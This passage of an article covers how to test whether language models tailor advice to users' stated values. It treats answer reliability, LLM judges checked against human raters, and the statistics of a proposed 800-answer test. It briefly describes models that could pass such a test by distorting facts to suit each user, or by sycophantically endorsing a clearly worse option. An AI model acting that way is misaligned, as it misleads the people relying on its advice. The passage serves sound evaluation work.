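Here r is the answer's reliability, estimated by the correlation between the two answers (0.47), and f is the share of the variation in answers that the client's other details predict (0.21). This gives 0.26 ÷ 0.79 = 0.33, so if a client's answer rises by one level, the adviser should treat their attitude as having risen by a third of a level. By this standard, the models moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have.

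That estimate is less certain than the measured swings. It assumes that when a model is told the answer is very reliable, its advice reflects the model's own standard for how advice should depend on attitude. It also depends on r, which is too low if many people really changed their minds. With a reliability of 0.8, higher than the researchers have seen for any single question, six models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would move about the right amount.

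The finding complicates any test of value sensitivity, because a tester who invents clients and rewards a model whenever its advice follows their answers can end up giving the highest score to the model that passes on the most noise in those answers. But making a model less responsive can harm people who meant what they said. When Bakshi and colleagues added a note that answers to the risk question were unreliable, the average share of stocks recommended to clients unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%.

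Asking the client about a changed answer worked much better. In a further test with 200 households, the client's answer was one level away from their previous one. When no question was asked, the models followed the new answer, which moved the recommendation by an average of 33.5 points. In a scripted exchange, the adviser then asked about the difference. If the client said they had picked the wrong statement, the recommendation moved by only 1.9 points. If they said the change was deliberate, the models followed it fully. Real clients may reply less clearly than scripted ones, but a test that never lets a model ask questions may penalise it for mistakes it would avoid in conversation.

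Testers can also reduce the noise by asking people several equivalent questions and averaging the answers. If one question has reliability r, the average of n questions has:

reliability of the average = nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three questions, each as reliable as the one on risk, would together reach a reliability of 0.73, but only if they measure the same thing. When the researchers added three questions about specific investments, the models' advice became more cautious, but for most models it became no steadier relative to how much it differed between people.

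### Can another model mark the answers?

Reading hundreds of free-text answers takes people a long time, so many testers have a language model mark them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked their automatic judges against people. In one study, 51 participants each read ten answers and rated how strongly each expressed six values, three relevant to the dilemma and three not. Over 3,060 ratings, the correlation between the participants' ratings and the judge's was 0.48.

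This is moderate agreement, and it may overstate how well the judge does its most important task, which is to tell which relevant value an answer puts first (achievement or caring, for example). Half the ratings were of irrelevant values, so some of the 0.48 could come just from recognising that an answer about a job offer has little to do with protecting nature.

People also noticed much less tailoring than a reader of the automatic scores might expect. Prompting raised human ratings of the two targeted values by only 0.19 points on the six-point scale. That is about a sixth of the gap in the ordinary answers, where participants rated the same values about 1.2 points above the irrelevant ones. People might notice more with the stronger steering methods. But if users can't see a difference that a judge reports, a tester should hesitate to call the advice better.

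In the other study, on logic, 52 participants gave 549 ratings of how well an answer's reasoning supported its recommendation, using the same instructions as the judge. Agreement was 0.21 between the judge and a human and 0.10 between two humans, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh take this as support for the judge. It suggests that the judge is at least as good as one person picked at random, but people agreed so little with each other that this is a low standard. If we treat 0.10 as the reliability of one person's rating, the formula for the reliability of averaged ratings implies that reaching 0.7 would take about 21 people per answer.

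The judge also scored the ordinary answers 0.13 points below the human ratings, but the fine-tuned model's answers 0.47 points below. The comparison between them would still have been fair if the two gaps had been equal. Because they weren't, fine-tuning appeared to lower the logic score by 0.56 points in the judge's ratings but by only 0.22 in the human ratings.

A judge is more reliable when its task is simple, such as recording which of two options an answer recommends. Testers can make its verdicts more trustworthy by hiding the user's statement from it, since the statement could reveal which option the answer should favour. To check the judge, they should also have people mark a sample of answers from every version of the test, because a check that pools the versions could miss a bias against one of them.

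### A test with 800 answers

Basu's matched-case pilot ran each version only once, so it couldn't separate the effect of a patient's values from ordinary variation between runs. A more reliable test might use 40 decisions about health, money, work and relationships, each with two reasonable options. The tester would write four versions of each decision.

| Version | What the user adds in the job decision | What it is for |
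|---|---|---|
| Value | "My partner's wishes come first" | Shows the advice for one priority |
| Opposite | "My career comes first" | Shows whether the advice changes |
| None | Nothing | Shows the default, and whether the model asks |
| Irrelevant detail | "I'm writing this on a train" | Shows whether any extra sentence changes the advice |

With five runs of each version, the test produces 40 × 4 × 5 = 800 answers. For each decision, the tester compares every answer to the value version with every answer to the opposite version, which makes 25 opposed pairs. The five answers to each version also make ten pairs in which both answers respond to the same prompt.

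Suppose the recommendation differs in 60% of the opposed pairs and in 25% of the identical repeats. Because the recommendation often changes even when nothing else has, only the 35-percentage-point difference can be attributed to the user's values.

Some of that could still come from the wording. Suppose the recommendation differs in 32% of pairs where one answer was given with the irrelevant detail and the other without it. Adding a meaningless sentence then accounts for 7 points more than repetition does, so a cautious tester would attribute 60 − 32 = 28 points to values.

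The excess can also make a real effect look small. Suppose that for one decision the model always picks one of the two options, and recommends the job in a share p of its answers to the career-first user and a share q of its answers to the partner-first user. On average, the excess is then:

difference in opposed pairs − difference in identical repeats = (p − q)²

If p is 80% and q is 20%, the excess is 0.6², or 36 percentage points. If p is 60% and q is 40%, it is only 4 points, even though the model recommends the job 20 points more often to the person who puts their career first. The tester should therefore report p − q as well as the excess.

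That figure also gives the direction of the change, which the excess does not. Before the test is run, a panel should record which option each statement favours. If 50% of the opposed pairs differ in the predicted direction and 10% in the reverse direction, the advice has shifted by 40 percentage points in the predicted direction. If the split is 30% and 30%, the average shift is zero, so the advice changes with the stated values but doesn't consistently follow them.

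A result based on 800 answers is less precise than it sounds, because answers about the same decision tend to be alike and there are only 40 decisions. If the excess varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the average is 35 ÷ √40, or about 5.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 46. Using more decisions would narrow the interval, but running each version 50 times would barely change it if most of the variation is between decisions.

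### What the recommendation alone can't show

A model could pass this test by distorting the facts to suit each user. It might tell the career-first user that long-distance relationships usually work out and the partner-first user that they usually fail. For each decision, the tester should list in advance the few facts that anyone making it would need, then check every answer for errors and omissions. The emphasis can differ between versions, but figures such as survival rates and salaries must stay the same.

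The test also needs some decisions where one option is better for almost anyone, so the advice should stay the same when the user's stated values change. For example, if the new employer is about to close, a model that tells the career-first user to take the job is sycophantic. Adding ten such decisions would expose a model that treats every stated value as an instruction.

When the user hasn't stated any priorities, the model's best response may be to ask about them, so the tester should count such questions separately from refusals to help. A scripted user can then reply with one of the two value statements, and the tester can check whether the model's next answer follows that statement. The model deserves less credit for asking about priorities the user has just stated.

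Scripted users know their priorities and state them in a sentence, which real people often can't do. A further trial could recruit people who face a real decision and let them talk to the chatbot for as many turns as they like. Participants only imagined the decision in 18 of the 43 trials that Witteman and colleagues reviewed.

Researchers should measure participants' priorities before the conversation, because talking to a model can shift them, and measure them again some days later. A randomly chosen comparison group could receive the same facts without the chatbot. After participants decide, researchers can check whether each person's choice fits their original priorities and whether they can name its main drawback. If someone's priorities have changed, researchers can ask why. Several months later, they can ask participants whether they stand by their decisions.

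Such a trial would have to be large. Witteman and colleagues report pooled results in which exercises designed to clarify patients' values reduced the share of choices that conflicted with those values by about 4 percentage points. If 20% of the comparison group made such a choice and a chatbot reduced this to 16%, researchers would need about 1,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with 100 people in each group would probably find no significant benefit even if the chatbot worked as well as those exercises.
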